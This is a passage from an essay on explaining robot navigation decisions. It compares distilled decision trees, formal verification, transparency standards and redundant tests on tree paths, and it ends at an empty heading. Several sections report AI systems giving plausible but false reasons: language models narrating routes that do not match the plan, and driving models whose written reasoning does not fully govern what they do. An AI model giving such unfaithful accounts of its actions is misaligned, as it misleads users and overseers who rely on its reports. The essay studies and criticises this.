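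Participants who were more satisfied with the comments also trusted the robot more, with a correlation of 0.949 (the maximum is 1). The two participants who were blind or visually impaired liked how definite the robot sounded, and one said "it wasn't guessing". But the robot sometimes announced turns that weren't there. The researchers measured satisfaction and trust, but not how often the comments matched the planner's route.

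Sometimes part of the explanation has no connection with the robot's decision. In *Trust Through Transparency* (2025), the language model receives a caption of the camera image and a summary of a heatmap. It is instructed to describe the view in one sentence and to end with a "random suitable rerouting phrase of your choice". A passer-by who hears that phrase will naturally take it for the robot's plan.

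In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) use a decision tree to keep a language model's explanations closer to the facts. Their software fits a surrogate tree to an agent's recorded actions, finds the path for the action in question, and asks the language model to turn that path into an explanation. They tested this on a simulated rescue team moving through a grid of 20 rooms. Some agents cleared rubble as soon as they found it, while others explored every room first. The researchers had written the agents' rules, so they knew the correct explanation for each action.

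The hardest cases were moves that fitted both strategies, such as going east when there was rubble and an unexplored room in that direction. For the agents that explored first, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 90% of 20 cases when it had the path. When it had only examples of the agent's moves, or no information about its behaviour, it was wrong every time. It gave the rubble as the reason for the move, which is plausible for an agent on a rescue mission but was false for these agents.

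In a test with 29 people, the explanations based on paths helped participants predict an agent's next move more than the same paths written out in fixed sentences did. This is some evidence that people can use a tree's contents more easily once they are turned into reasons. But participants couldn't reliably spot invented facts. They also liked explanations based on examples of moves about as much as those based on paths, and some preferred an explanation even though they admitted it didn't fit the agent's strategy.

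The surrogate trees matched the rescue agents' actions between 83% and 100% of the time, and matched agents' actions in two other games about 75% to 78% of the time. An explanation could therefore be wrong because the tree did not match the agent or because the language model misdescribed the tree. With a replacement tree, only the second error is possible, which is a good argument for combining the two methods on a real robot.

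It is less clear whether the results would carry over. Zhang and colleagues expect their method to suit statements like "the robot went to the kitchen" better than a series of speed commands. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that earlier methods for explaining plans rely on separate, labelled actions and don't transfer to planners that handle continuous, uncertain motion.

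### Checking a reason against behaviour

Papagni and Koeszegi argue that explanations should aim to be plausible, because no explanation is perfect and people look for stories that make sense to them. The danger, as the studies above show, is that people accept plausible explanations that are false, and may trust a robot more because of them.

Zerilli would reply that we can test a reason by what it predicts. This works only if the test includes situations in which rival reasons predict different things. For example, Remman and Lekkas's robot turned left by default. Someone who saw it go round a box might say it went left because there was more room on that side. This explanation would often predict correctly in a cluttered room, since the robot did turn right when something blocked the left. It fails only when both sides are equally open and the robot goes left anyway.

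*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to driving models that write out their reasoning before they steer. Suppose a model writes that it is changing lanes because a fallen tree blocks the road. If that is the real reason, the model should drive straight on when the researchers edit the tree out of the image. The researchers could also overwrite "keep lane" with "turn right" in the model's reasoning and see whether the car turns.

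They first compared a driving model's performance on 200 scenes before and after extra training that rewarded better driving. The driving often improved when the written reasoning hadn't, which suggests that the reasoning didn't fully determine the driving. They then trained a model with rewards for reasoning that matched the scene and the action and didn't contradict itself. It responded 1.6 times as well as a leading model to edited scenes of rare events. But they also point out that perfectly consistent reasoning can accompany an action that the model computed in some other way, so checking for consistency can reveal a false reason but can't confirm that a reason is true.

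So the reply to the worry about fluent falsehoods is sound, but it relies on testing that the listener may be unable to do. A passer-by can't rearrange the room and run the robot again. Somebody has to do the testing beforehand, and the evidence from the guide robot suggests that users' satisfaction can't replace it.

### Whether a learned tree has reasons

A person wrote one of SemaFORR's Advisors to move the robot away from walls that are too close, so it is easy to give that reason when the robot does so. Nobody wrote the tests in a distilled tree. CART chose them, and it may have picked a distant patch of floor only because that patch happened to be occupied in many of the recordings where the expert turned left.

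Baum and colleagues' account still allows a tree to have reasons. They count a system as reasoning, in a thin sense, if it reliably reaches certain conclusions when it has certain information, and even the five-sector tree does that. This seems too broad if it makes every test on a path a reason. A better candidate for a reason is a test that is in the tree because it helps the robot do something that training rewarded. "Patch ahead occupied" probably qualifies when it leads to a turn, because the expert learned to turn under a penalty for collisions and the tree copied the expert. The accidental test on the distant patch doesn't qualify. The two tests look alike in the tree, so telling them apart takes the kind of testing described above.

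The leaves that Roth and colleagues repaired are an exception. Their software changed some leaves to stop the robot freezing, and an engineer could label each one with that purpose. The robot could then give a true answer to "what for?" whenever it reached one of them.

Zerilli would care less about whether the tree really has reasons than about whether treating the robot as an agent helps us predict it. It usually does. If we assume the robot wants to reach the door and avoid the boxes, we can predict that it will probably go round them, and that if someone pushes it off course, it will probably head for the door again. But this approach fails when the robot freezes or oscillates, because nobody would expect either from a robot with those aims.

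Explanations that cite a robot's aims and beliefs are least accurate when it malfunctions, which is also when people are surprised and most want an explanation. Zerilli accepts that malfunctions call for a deeper account. A decision tree can help provide one, because an engineer can look up the leaf that keeps a frozen robot still. A passer-by doesn't need to hear about the leaf. "It's stuck, and it probably won't move until you move the box" accurately describes how the tree behaves, and they can act on it.

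## The view that a tree should be judged by what it lets people check

A hospital manager deciding whether to allow a delivery robot on the wards wants to know whether it could run into a patient and, if it did, whether anyone could find the fault. She probably doesn't care why it made a particular left turn. On the last of the four views, a decision tree is useful if it helps people answer questions like hers. Whether it also "explains" the robot's decisions matters much less, partly because people use that word for so many different things.

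### The aims behind the word "explainable"

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that AI systems should have to be explainable or interpretable at all. Pedeferri (2021), in *Against Interpretability*, summarises her argument. Calling a system interpretable if people can understand it leaves open whether they must understand the output, the inner workings or the justification for the output. Understanding one of these may not help with another. The chain of causes inside a neural network doesn't justify its output, just as describing how your neurons fired doesn't justify your answer to a question. Krishnan also points out that people mostly want interpretability as a means to something else, such as fairness or privacy, and she recommends pursuing those aims directly, with whatever tools work.

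For a robot, this is often good advice. An engineer who wants to prevent collisions can add a switch that cuts the motors when anything comes too close, and the switch works whether a tree or a network is steering. An engineer who wants to know how often the robot crashes can count the crashes. In XAI-N's test, these counts showed that the newly extracted tree crashed far more often than the network it copied.

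Direct testing is limited to what someone thought to test. Reading a model can reveal a problem nobody was looking for, as Rudin's team found with its data on New York's electrical grid. Krishnan doesn't claim that her case for giving up the concept is decisive. But if she is right, anyone who recommends a tree should be able to name a check that the tree makes possible, or at least easier.

Reading a tree is a poor check for fairness. In *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Leblanc (2023) writes that an interpretable model gives people "clarity, not a guarantee". Leblanc explains that leaving a sensitive feature out of a model doesn't make the model fair, because harmless-looking features may carry the same information. XAI-N's tree has no feature for wheelchairs, but a wheelchair covers more floor than a standing person does, so the robot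 could still treat wheelchair users differently. To find out, engineers would have to send wheelchair users and standing people past the robot many times and compare the results.

*Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) sorts explanations into four types by what they help people change. Each type has its own standard of success. The last column of this table applies the types to a navigation robot.

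| Type | What it provides | When it succeeds | Robot example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | The mechanism behind a particular output | Changing that mechanism changes the output | The leaf that keeps the robot still |
| Expectation | General regularities in the model's behaviour | The regularities hold across many inputs | The robot never drives into an occupied patch |
| Explication | An account for a particular person | That person understands it | "It's stuck until you move the box" |
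| Role | A justification for using the system in its setting | The system meets society's expectations of that role | Whether a robot that can't recognise wheelchairs should wait on kerb ramps |

Success with one type doesn't guarantee success with the others, although they depend on each other. An account that people understand should rest on an accurate diagnosis, or it may be persuasive but false. A model whose general behaviour is predictable still needs diagnostic checks to confirm that it works properly. Yao compares diagnostic tools to an aircraft's flight recorder, which preserves the state of the plane before a crash but doesn't cover the maintenance crews or operating rules that may have caused it. Yao would prefer researchers to call such tools "diagnostics" and reserve "explanation" for something fuller. XAI-N's tree served as a diagnostic tool when software used it to locate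 faulty leaves.

Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argues that we can judge a method only once we know what someone wants explained, who they are and why they want it. A method can therefore suit one person and fail another. The claim that decision trees are explainable doesn't specify any of these things. A more specific claim, which is true of XAI-N, is that a tree lets an engineer find the leaf that made the robot freeze, so that she can change it.

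### What the standards require

Engineering standards also start from the needs of particular groups. IEEE 7001, from the engineers' association IEEE, deals with the transparency of autonomous systems. According to AI Standards Hub's *IEEE 7001-2021*, it came out in March 2022 and applies to physical systems such as care robots as well as to software. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft version. It defines transparency as a transfer of honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form that means something to the person receiving it. The draft has separate scales from 0 to 5 for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. (The final standard also has five levels for each group, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.)

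In the draft, a robot reaches level 1 for users if it comes with a manual on how it behaves in different circumstances, and level 2 if the manual is an interactive simulation. Level 3 requires a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 requires one that answers "what would you do if…?" People in Wachowiak and colleagues' study rated this second kind of question most important. For accident investigators, the lower levels require recordings of the robot's surroundings, sensor readings and movements, and level 4 also requires the reasons for the robot's high-level decisions.

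A replacement tree would help with several of these. The path through it could supply the facts for a "why?" answer, and software could answer some "what if?" questions by feeding it altered readings. The robot could also log the number of the leaf it reached at each step for investigators to use. That number identifies every test the robot ran but doesn't record the readings.

However, the draft doesn't require any particular kind of controller, and a network with added software could reach the same levels if its answers were accurate. Some robots may not need to answer such questions. Winfield and colleagues consider a fictional company that designs a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals. They decide that its users need a manual and an interactive guide but no "why?" function, because the robot has few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds. They don't consider logged reasons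 essential either, partly because this robot doesn't learn. A robot with a trained controller might well need more than this.

The drafters also ask whether something is transparent if we can inspect every part of it but can't understand the behaviour that emerges from the parts. They have deep neural networks in mind, but we could ask the same about large decision trees, such as MSVIPER's 411-node tree for avoiding obstacles.

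The US standards institute NIST has published principles instead of levels. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose that an explainable system should:

- supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes (explanation);
- make them understandable to the people they are for (meaningful);
- correctly reflect how it arrived at the output (explanation accuracy);
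- operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output (knowledge limits).

A replacement tree easily meets the first and third principles. Explanation accuracy doesn't depend on whether the decision was good, so the paths through XAI-N's tree were accurate even in the runs that ended in a crash. Whether a path is meaningful depends on the reader. Phillips and colleagues note that a detailed explanation may be accurate but of little use to some audiences.

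Ordinary decision trees do badly on knowledge limits because they assign an action to every possible list of feature values, including readings from a broken sensor or a kind of room that never came up in training. A reader can't tell from the path that the robot is in a situation it wasn't trained for. Engineers could store the range of training situations behind each leaf and stop the robot when its readings fall outside that range, but they could add a similar check to a network.

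ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability, in September 2025. It covers methods for meeting the objectives of groups such as industry, policy makers and end users. The scope statement in Singapore Standards eShop's *ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* also includes guidance on which methods suit which objectives over a system's life. This resembles Buchholz's approach of choosing an aim before a method.

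Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* uses "interpretability" for how a model works, "transparency" for how people designed, tested and govern the system, and "traceability" for the records an investigator would need. A tree helps mainly with interpretability. If the robot logged neither its sensor readings nor the leaves it reached, nobody can tell after an accident which path it took through the tree, however readable the tree is.

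### How a solver checks a tree

Safety certifiers want evidence about situations that nobody has tested. Trees can provide some of it with little computation, because each leaf assigns one action to a whole range of possible inputs. Suppose the robot must never drive forward when the patch directly ahead is occupied. Software can check whether the path to each "drive forward" leaf requires that patch to be free. If every path does, the rule holds for all possible inputs. If one doesn't, the software has found a combination of readings that breaks the rule, though no real room may be able to produce it.

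Software can also work out how far the readings would have to change before the action changed, which Bastani and colleagues call robustness. Suppose a robot has 1.2 metres of space ahead and 0.9 on the left, and drives forward. One "stop" leaf applies when there is less than 1 metre ahead and less than 0.5 on the left. The robot would reach that leaf only if the reading ahead fell by more than 20 centimetres and the left reading fell by more than 40, so errors of up to 40 centimetres in each reading can't trigger it. The software repeats this for every leaf with a different action and takes the smallest result.

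Bastani and colleagues checked the robustness of their 769-node tree for the Atari version of Pong. Checking each of five game positions took just under 2.9 seconds. Reluplex, a tool for checking neural networks, took between 12 seconds and nearly 11 minutes to check a network at four of the same positions, and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour. Trees are much easier to check in this way. But robustness only means that the action stays the same when the readings vary, so a robot could pass the check while driving towards a glass door.

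Proving that a robot won't hit the door requires more than the tree. Suppose a robot drives forward whenever it has more than 1 metre of space ahead, and otherwise stops. Each forward command carries it 30 centimetres. If *d* is the distance to the door, a collision would need a value of *d* that satisfies both

d > 1 and d − 0.3 ≤ 0

No such value exists, so the robot never reaches the door. Now suppose the floor is wet and each command carries the robot 1.2 metres before it can stop. The second condition becomes d − 1.2 ≤ 0. A distance of 1.1 metres satisfies both conditions, so the proof no longer holds, even though the tree hasn't changed.

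Real proofs have the same structure with more variables and more steps. The engineer writes down a set of starting states, a forbidden set, and a rule *f* for how the world changes. If π(s) is the action that the tree chooses in state *s*, then

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(sₜ))

A solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions, searches for a starting state that leads to a forbidden one within a given number of steps. If it finds one, the engineer has a specific failure to study. If it proves none exists, the robot is safe for that many steps, provided *f* is right.

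Bastani and colleagues could write down *f* for their simplified Pong. A ball moves in straight lines and bounces off the walls, the ceiling and a paddle at the bottom. Five numbers describe the game: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. They wanted to show that a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps. The same result would then apply again from wherever the ball returned, so it would cover games of any length.

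The 31-node tree had a perfect average score over 50 test games, but the solver found a case in which it could lose. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. Bastani and colleagues examined this case and found that the tree chose a clearly bad action in one region. They added a test at the top of the tree to select a safer action there, ran the solver again, and proved that the new tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 also solved the problem. Every check took less than five seconds. The original network didn't fail in the case the solver found, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it would fail in others.

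Their results for balancing a pole on a moving cart are more limited. They proved that a three-node tree keeps the pole up, but only for the first ten steps, from starting positions close to upright, and with a simplified, linear version of the physics. In a related task where the cart had to stay in place, the network and the tree copied from it both got perfect scores, but neither was stable, so the pole and cart wouldn't settle back to the centre after a small disturbance. Bastani and colleagues had to make another tree from a different expert, which calculates its actions from the equations of motion. They proved that this tree was stable near the centre, again using an approximation of the physics.

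They couldn't prove that their tree for Atari Pong never loses, because they didn't have the equations for that game. The problem is harder for a lidar robot in a hospital, because the rule *f* would have to cover how the wheels respond, where the walls and beds are, what the lidar would read from each position, and how people move. Engineers could allow for any movement up to a certain speed, but someone can walk into even a stationary robot, so they would have to forbid something narrower than all contact, such as touching a person while driving. Roth and colleagues cite the available verification tools as one attraction of trees, but they tested XAI-N by running it.

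### Faults that no single leaf contains

XAI-N's repairs show where reading a tree works and where it doesn't. The software found leaves that could cause freezing by inspecting the tree, but had to run the robot in simulation to find those involved in oscillation. A small example shows why. Suppose a robot in a corridor has this tree:

```
left wall closer than 50 cm?    -- yes -->  steer right
      | no
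right wall closer than 50 cm?   -- yes -->  steer left
      | no
drive straight
```

Each steering command moves the robot 30 centimetres sideways. In a corridor 1.1 metres wide, a robot 40 centimetres from the left wall steers right, which leaves it 40 centimetres from the right wall. It then steers left, back to where it started, and keeps swinging for the length of the corridor. In a corridor 1.5 metres wide, the same robot steers right once and then drives straight.

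If *x* is the distance to the left wall, *w* the width of the corridor and *s* the sideways movement, all in metres, the robot can swing back and forth only if

x < 0.5 and w − (x + s) < 0.5

Adding the two conditions gives w < 1 + s. The robot can therefore oscillate in any corridor narrower than 1.3 metres if its sideways steps are 30 centimetres, but only in those narrower than 1.1 metres if they are 10 centimetres. This probably explains much of the success of XAI-N's repair, which slowed the robot's turns.

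The fault can still be analyzed even though no single leaf contains it. The formula above came from the tree and a statement of how the robot moves, without running anything, and the solver found the swinging paddle in Pong in much the same way. Roth and colleagues needed a simulator because nobody has such a formula for a room full of boxes and pedestrians, but 20 simulated runs reveal only the oscillation that happens in those runs.

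Even freezing can't always be identified from a single leaf. After XAI-N's robot stands still for a step, the feature that records its previous action may change, and the tree may then choose a different action. The software doesn't check for this, so it can flag a leaf that the robot would leave immediately. It would also miss a robot that is stuck rotating left and then right in front of a box, because neither leaf's action is "stay still".

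Reading a tree's tests and actions also can't show how much data each leaf is based on. Leblanc illustrates the general problem with Anscombe's quartet, four sets of points that look very different on a graph but give nearly the same fitted line. Someone who sees only the line can't tell which set it came from. Similarly, a "rotate left" leaf looks the same whether CART based it on 2,000 recorded situations or on two, though engineers can store those counts with the tree.

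### Explaining a route

Suppose someone asks why the robot went round the left side of a table. If the manoeuvre took four seconds and the robot made ten decisions a second, a complete printout from a tree like MSVIPER's would contain 40 paths of up to 16 tests each. Every path would be accurate, but none would describe going round a table. The route resulted from the tree, the furniture and the robot's movements together, and the printout shows only what the tree contributed.

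Some researchers try to bridge this gap with *distal* explanations, which account for an action by a later one that it makes possible. For example, the explanation might be that the robot turned left to reach the opening by the wall, because from there it could drive straight to the door. This sounds much more like an answer to the question, but the tree alone can't provide it. Engineers would have to add a model, learned from recorded runs, of which actions usually lead to which later ones. That model could be wrong even when every path through the tree is right.

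Yaacov and colleagues' crash analysis avoids this by rerunning the whole drive with obstacles removed. A similar method could find the decision that settled a route. Software would replay the run, change one left turn to a right turn, and let the robot carry on. If the robot then went round the right side of the table instead of returning to the left, that turn decided the route, and the tree path behind it is the one worth showing to the person who asked. The replays would work equally well with a network, but an engineer could then use the tree to find which tests produced the decisive turn and which leaf to change.

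### A readable tree for a power grid

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) give a recent example from outside robotics in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*. Their controller changes the connections in a simulated electricity grid with 14 substations and 20 lines to keep the lines from overloading. It chooses from 219 actions. They trained a neural network, then fitted a decision tree to the choices it made when at least one line was above 85% of its limit. The tree has 199 nodes, 100 of them leaves.

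The tree kept the grid running to the end in 59 of 100 simulated periods of about three weeks, compared with 37 for the network and three for a controller that did nothing. This may be partly because the network sometimes picks a worse action at random, whereas the tree always makes the same choice in the same situation.

The tree is also fairly easy to inspect. Its first split depends on how one element of the grid is connected, and a single leaf near the top covers almost 90% of the recorded situations. An engineer who reads the short path to that leaf learns what the tree does most of the time, but not how the network works. The tree picked the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test situations, but it relied mainly on how the grid was connected, while the network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were. Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that the tree's rules may carry over poorly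 to a grid with the same connections but different electrical conditions.

In one of the periods that the tree survived, it briefly loaded a line to more than 120% of its limit. The simulator allows short overloads, so this didn't count as a failure, and it didn't show in the total reward. Reading the tree probably wouldn't have revealed it either, because the load on a line depends on how power flows through the whole grid after a switch. The researchers noticed it by plotting the loads during the run.

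Dmitruka and Freivalds conclude that the tree is "an interpretable controller candidate, not a safety-certified system". They didn't formally verify it, and they would want filters that block dangerous actions, checks on what would happen if a component failed, and a cautious fallback for unfamiliar conditions before anyone used it on a real grid.

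## Whether the path through a tree states why the robot acted

The path through a replacement tree correctly lists the tests that the software ran. But some of those tests may have made no difference to the action, and the path may leave out a reading that did matter, because the software never tested it. Both problems are easy to see in the five-sector tree, which tests sectors 1 to 5 in order and stops the robot as soon as it finds a blocked one.

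### Sufficient conditions and changes

Let v be the robot's list of readings and π(v) the action that the policy chooses for it. A set of features A is sufficient for the action if

π(x) = π(v) for every x that matches v on all the features in A

As long as these readings stay the same, the action stays the same whatever the other readings are. The set of readings is a *minimal sufficient condition* if dropping any one of them would break this guarantee. The formal literature calls such a set an abductive explanation, and it answers the question "why?"

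A set of features C can change the action if

π(x) ≠ π(v) for some x that differs from v only on features in C

C is a *minimal change* if no smaller part of it could change the action. The formal name for a minimal change is a contrastive explanation, and it explains why the robot didn't do something else.

Three situations show how these differ from the path:

| Blocked sectors | Path | Minimal sufficient conditions | Minimal changes |
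|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 clear, 5 blocked | "5 is blocked" | Clear 5 |
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 clear | "All five are clear" | Block any one sector |
| 2 and 5 | 1 clear, 2 blocked | "2 is blocked"; "5 is blocked" | Clear both 2 and 5 |

When only sector 5 is blocked, the path lists five tests, but the obstacle in sector 5 is enough to guarantee that the robot stops. It would stop under all 16 combinations of the other four sectors. When every sector is clear, the path also lists five tests, but all five are needed to guarantee that the robot doesn't stop, because an obstacle in any sector would stop it. The two paths test the same sectors in the same order, and the printouts don't show that four of the tests are redundant in the first path.

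When sectors 2 and 5 are blocked, the path ends at sector 2. Someone who reads "sector 1 clear, sector 2 blocked" would expect the robot to move if sector 2 were clear. But the software would then test sectors 3, 4 and 5, find sector 5 blocked, and still stop the robot. The robot would move only if both sectors were clear, so sector 5 is part of the minimal change even though the software never tested it.

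The last two columns of the table are related because a sufficient condition must include at least one feature from every minimal change. Otherwise, the change could happen while the condition still held. With sectors 2 and 5 blocked, the only minimal change involves two sectors, so either sector is a sufficient condition. With every sector clear, there are five minimal changes of one sector each, so the condition must include all five sectors.

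### Why a different tree wouldn't help

*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) proves that, for some policies, every decision tree has a path with redundant tests. One example is a function of *m* on/off features that outputs 1 if at least one of them is on. Any decision tree that computes this function correctly has a path of *m* tests that ends in 1, although the result of one of those tests is enough to guarantee the output.

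The proof starts at the top of the tree and assumes that the tree never tests a feature whose value is already settled. If the first feature tested is on, the answer is 1 and the path ends. If it is off, the rest of the tree has to determine whether at least one of the remaining *m* − 1 features is on. This is the same problem with one feature fewer, so the argument repeats. After *m* − 1 features have turned out to be off, the answer still depends on the last one. If that one is on, the path has *m* tests, but the last feature alone guarantees the output.

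If "on" means "blocked" and the output 1 means "stop", this is the five-sector robot's policy. Each of the 120 possible test orders therefore produces a path with four redundant tests, and reordering the tests only changes which sector is tested last. In the tree as drawn, four of the six paths contain at least one redundant test, and those four paths handle 15 of the 32 situations.

Yet every node in the tree is necessary. Without the test on sector 3, for instance, the robot would drive forward when only sector 3 was blocked. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* recommends pruning trees until people can read and simulate them, but pruning cannot remove this kind of redundancy without changing what the robot does.

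### How common redundant tests are

Izza and colleagues also looked for redundancy in trees that other researchers had published. They paid particular attention to programs that search for the best tree while penalising size, since these programs are designed to produce readable trees. In the trees from two such programs, between 55% and 75% of the paths contained redundant features. Each tree had only five to nine paths, so the percentages reflect small counts, such as three paths out of five or six out of eight.

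Izza and colleagues examine a tree that classifies tic-tac-toe boards by which squares hold an x. One path in it tests five squares, but the x's in the top-right and bottom-right corners already guarantee the answer. They confirmed this by checking all eight combinations of the other three squares. They also list 24 example trees from textbooks and articles, and every one has at least one path with an unnecessary test.

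A broader test used two tree-learning programs on 67 public data sets. On average, 32.1% of the paths were redundant with one program and 46.9% with the other. The share varied widely between data sets. In the first program's trees, it was 86% for a data set about cars and zero for one about handwritten digits.

Very deep trees had the longest redundant paths. In a tree of 9,969 nodes, a path of 48 tests reduced to nine features, and in a smaller tree, a path of 40 tests reduced to five or six. The second program often produces paths that test one feature several times with different cutoffs, which may explain part of this reduction. XAI-N's floor patches are either occupied or free, so a path never needs to test the same patch feature twice.

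Izza and colleagues studied trees that classify data rather than steer robots, so their percentages may not apply to navigation. Still, there is good reason to expect redundant tests in navigation trees too. The 621-node XAI-N tree has 311 leaves but only six actions, an average of about 52 leaves per action. When so many leaves share an action, a different result on one test will often lead to the same command.

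### Removing redundant tests by machine

Fortunately, software can remove redundant tests quickly. One of Izza and colleagues' algorithms goes through the features on a path and tries to do without each in turn. When only sector 5 is blocked, it works like this:

1. It starts with the five facts on the path. Any sector that the path didn't test would count as free, meaning that it could be either clear or blocked, but here there are none.
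2. It frees sector 1 and searches the tree, following both branches at sector 1 and only the recorded branch everywhere else. The "blocked" branch ends at "stop" immediately. The "clear" branch leads through sectors 2, 3 and 4 to sector 5, which is blocked, and also ends at "stop". The search can't reach "drive forward", so sector 1 is redundant and stays free.
3. It frees sectors 2, 3 and 4 in the same way, one after another. Every search still ends only at "stop", so these sectors stay free too.
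4. It frees sector 5. Now the search can follow the "clear" branch at every sector and reach "drive forward". Sector 5 therefore has to stay in the explanation.

The result is "sector 5 is blocked". The algorithm searches the tree once for each feature on the path. MSVIPER's tree has 411 nodes and at most 16 tests on a path, so the algorithm visits at most 16 × 411 = 6,576 nodes, which takes a computer almost no time. In Izza and colleagues' experiments, removing the redundancy from an entire tree took an average of 0.06 seconds for trees from one learning program and 0.29 seconds for trees from the other.

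When sectors 2 and 5 are both blocked, the algorithm's answer depends on where it starts. If it starts from the path, sectors 3, 4 and 5 are already free, and it returns "sector 2 is blocked". If it starts from all five readings, it frees sector 1 and then sector 2, because sector 5 is still fixed as blocked and guarantees the stop. It ends with "sector 5 is blocked", which is a correct sufficient condition, but the software never tested sector 5. Izza and colleagues prefer to start from the path, since a condition from outside it gives little insight into the situations that the path covers.

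That preference is reasonable when an explanation lists conditions sufficient for the robot's action, but risky when it lists changes that would alter the action. If the software considers only features on the path, the minimal change it reports is "clear sector 2". Izza and colleagues prove that such a change is always part of a complete one, but other changes may also be needed. In this example, an onlooker who cleared sector 2 would find that the robot still didn't move.

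To find the complete change, software has to use all the readings. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* describes a method that works up from the leaves and counts how many readings would have to change to reach a different action. The count is one at the node for sector 5 and stays at one for sectors 4 and 3, which are already clear. Sector 2 is blocked, which raises the count to two, and sector 1 is clear, so the count at the top of the tree is two. The readings that would have to change are those for sectors 2 and 5.

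These methods treat every combination of readings as possible, which can make reasons longer than necessary. Suppose every obstacle blocks at least two neighbouring sectors. If sectors 2 and 4 are clear, then 1, 3 and 5 must be clear too, so two facts rather than five are enough to guarantee that the robot drives forward. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) automatically removes redundant tests from its trees, but not for a set of grid worlds, because facts about one square limit each other there (if a square holds a wall, it can't hold anything else). Izza and colleagues say that a version of their method can account for such constraints if engineers write them as simple rules, such as "if sectors 1 and 3 are clear, so is sector 2". For lidar, someone would have to work out which rules hold in real rooms.

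### Why the shortest reason is harder to find

A condition that guarantees the robot's action may not be the shortest one, even if dropping any fact from it would break the guarantee. Suppose a different robot stops if sector 3 is blocked, or if sectors 1 and 2 are both blocked, and all three are blocked now. If the software drops sector 3 first, it has to keep both sectors 1 and 2 to guarantee the stop, so it reports two facts. If it drops sector 1 first, it can then drop sector 2 as well, and it reports only "sector 3 is blocked".

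Trying every order soon becomes impractical as the number of features grows, and there may be no fast way to find the smallest sufficient condition. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* proves that this problem is NP-complete even for decision trees. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) contrasts it with finding the smallest change to the inputs that would alter the decision, which software can do quickly for a tree.

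Each leaf with a different action has its own set of readings that would have to change to reach it. The smallest change is the smallest of these sets, but a sufficient condition has to include at least one reading from every set. The sector 3 reading may belong to several sets at once, but with hundreds of overlapping sets it is hard to find the smallest combination of readings that includes one from each. *ExplAIner* (2026), which presents a language for asking questions about classifiers, proves that the basic logic behind the language can't express "smallest sufficient condition" for decision trees in general.

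This matters less than it sounds for current navigation trees, because a path with 16 tests has only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 subsets, and a computer could check them all. Checking every subset of XAI-N's 213 features would be infeasible, but an explanation limited to the path doesn't require that.

Rewriting the tree as if-then rules might make the robot's decisions harder to explain, even though the rules look simpler. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) shows that some kinds of explanation are harder to compute for an unordered set of rules than for a decision tree.

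Another way to get shorter reasons is to accept conditions that lead to the action in most situations instead of all of them, but this has odd results. The five-sector robot stops in 31 of its 32 situations, or 97%. If a condition only has to be right 95% of the time, an empty list of facts is a sufficient reason for every stop. Adding the fact that sector 1 is clear lowers the share to 15 out of 16, or 94%, which is too low to count as a sufficient reason.

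Adding a true fact can break a relaxed guarantee but not a strict one, so software can't rely on dropping one fact at a time. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that even finding a relaxed condition from which no fact can be dropped is hard. Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, shows that finding approximate answers is hard too. Under a common assumption about hard problems, no fast method can always distinguish a decision that a few facts almost guarantee from one that needs nearly all the facts to be even slightly likely.

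### Many trees and many reasons for one action

Rudin's research group has also concluded that paths can mislead. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025), which Rudin co-authored, points out that a tree specifies an order of tests as well as a policy, and that the order is often arbitrary. If sector 1's reading is missing and sector 2 is blocked, the five-sector tree cannot get past its first test, although the robot should stop whether sector 1 is blocked or clear. The paper rewrites each tree as a list of conditions without redundant facts. For the toy robot, the list would be "stop if 1 is blocked, or 2, or 3, or 4, or 5" and "drive forward if all five are clear". All 120 versions of the tree turn into this list.

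McTavish and colleagues also counted how often different trees represent the same function. For the COMPAS data on repeat arrests, they found an average of 12,785 nearly optimal trees, which represented only 2,135 different functions. An engineer who picks one of several equivalent trees also picks, usually without meaning to, which features will appear in its explanations.

For the five-sector robot, the list is easier to understand than the tree because it states the whole policy in two lines. Converting a large navigation tree to such a list may not be practical. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) proves that the conversion can take exponentially long, and gives faster methods that answer the same questions from the tree itself.

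They also show that a single decision can have very many minimal sufficient conditions. In their example, seven features are all on, and the output changes only if feature 7 goes off or if both features in one of three pairs do. A minimal sufficient condition must contain feature 7 and one feature from each pair, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of them. Each additional pair adds six nodes to the tree and doubles the number of conditions, so a tree of 63 nodes can have at least 1,024 equally good reasons for one output. Software that prints one of them gives a true reason, but it would be misleading to call it the only reason for the action.

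### The case for the path

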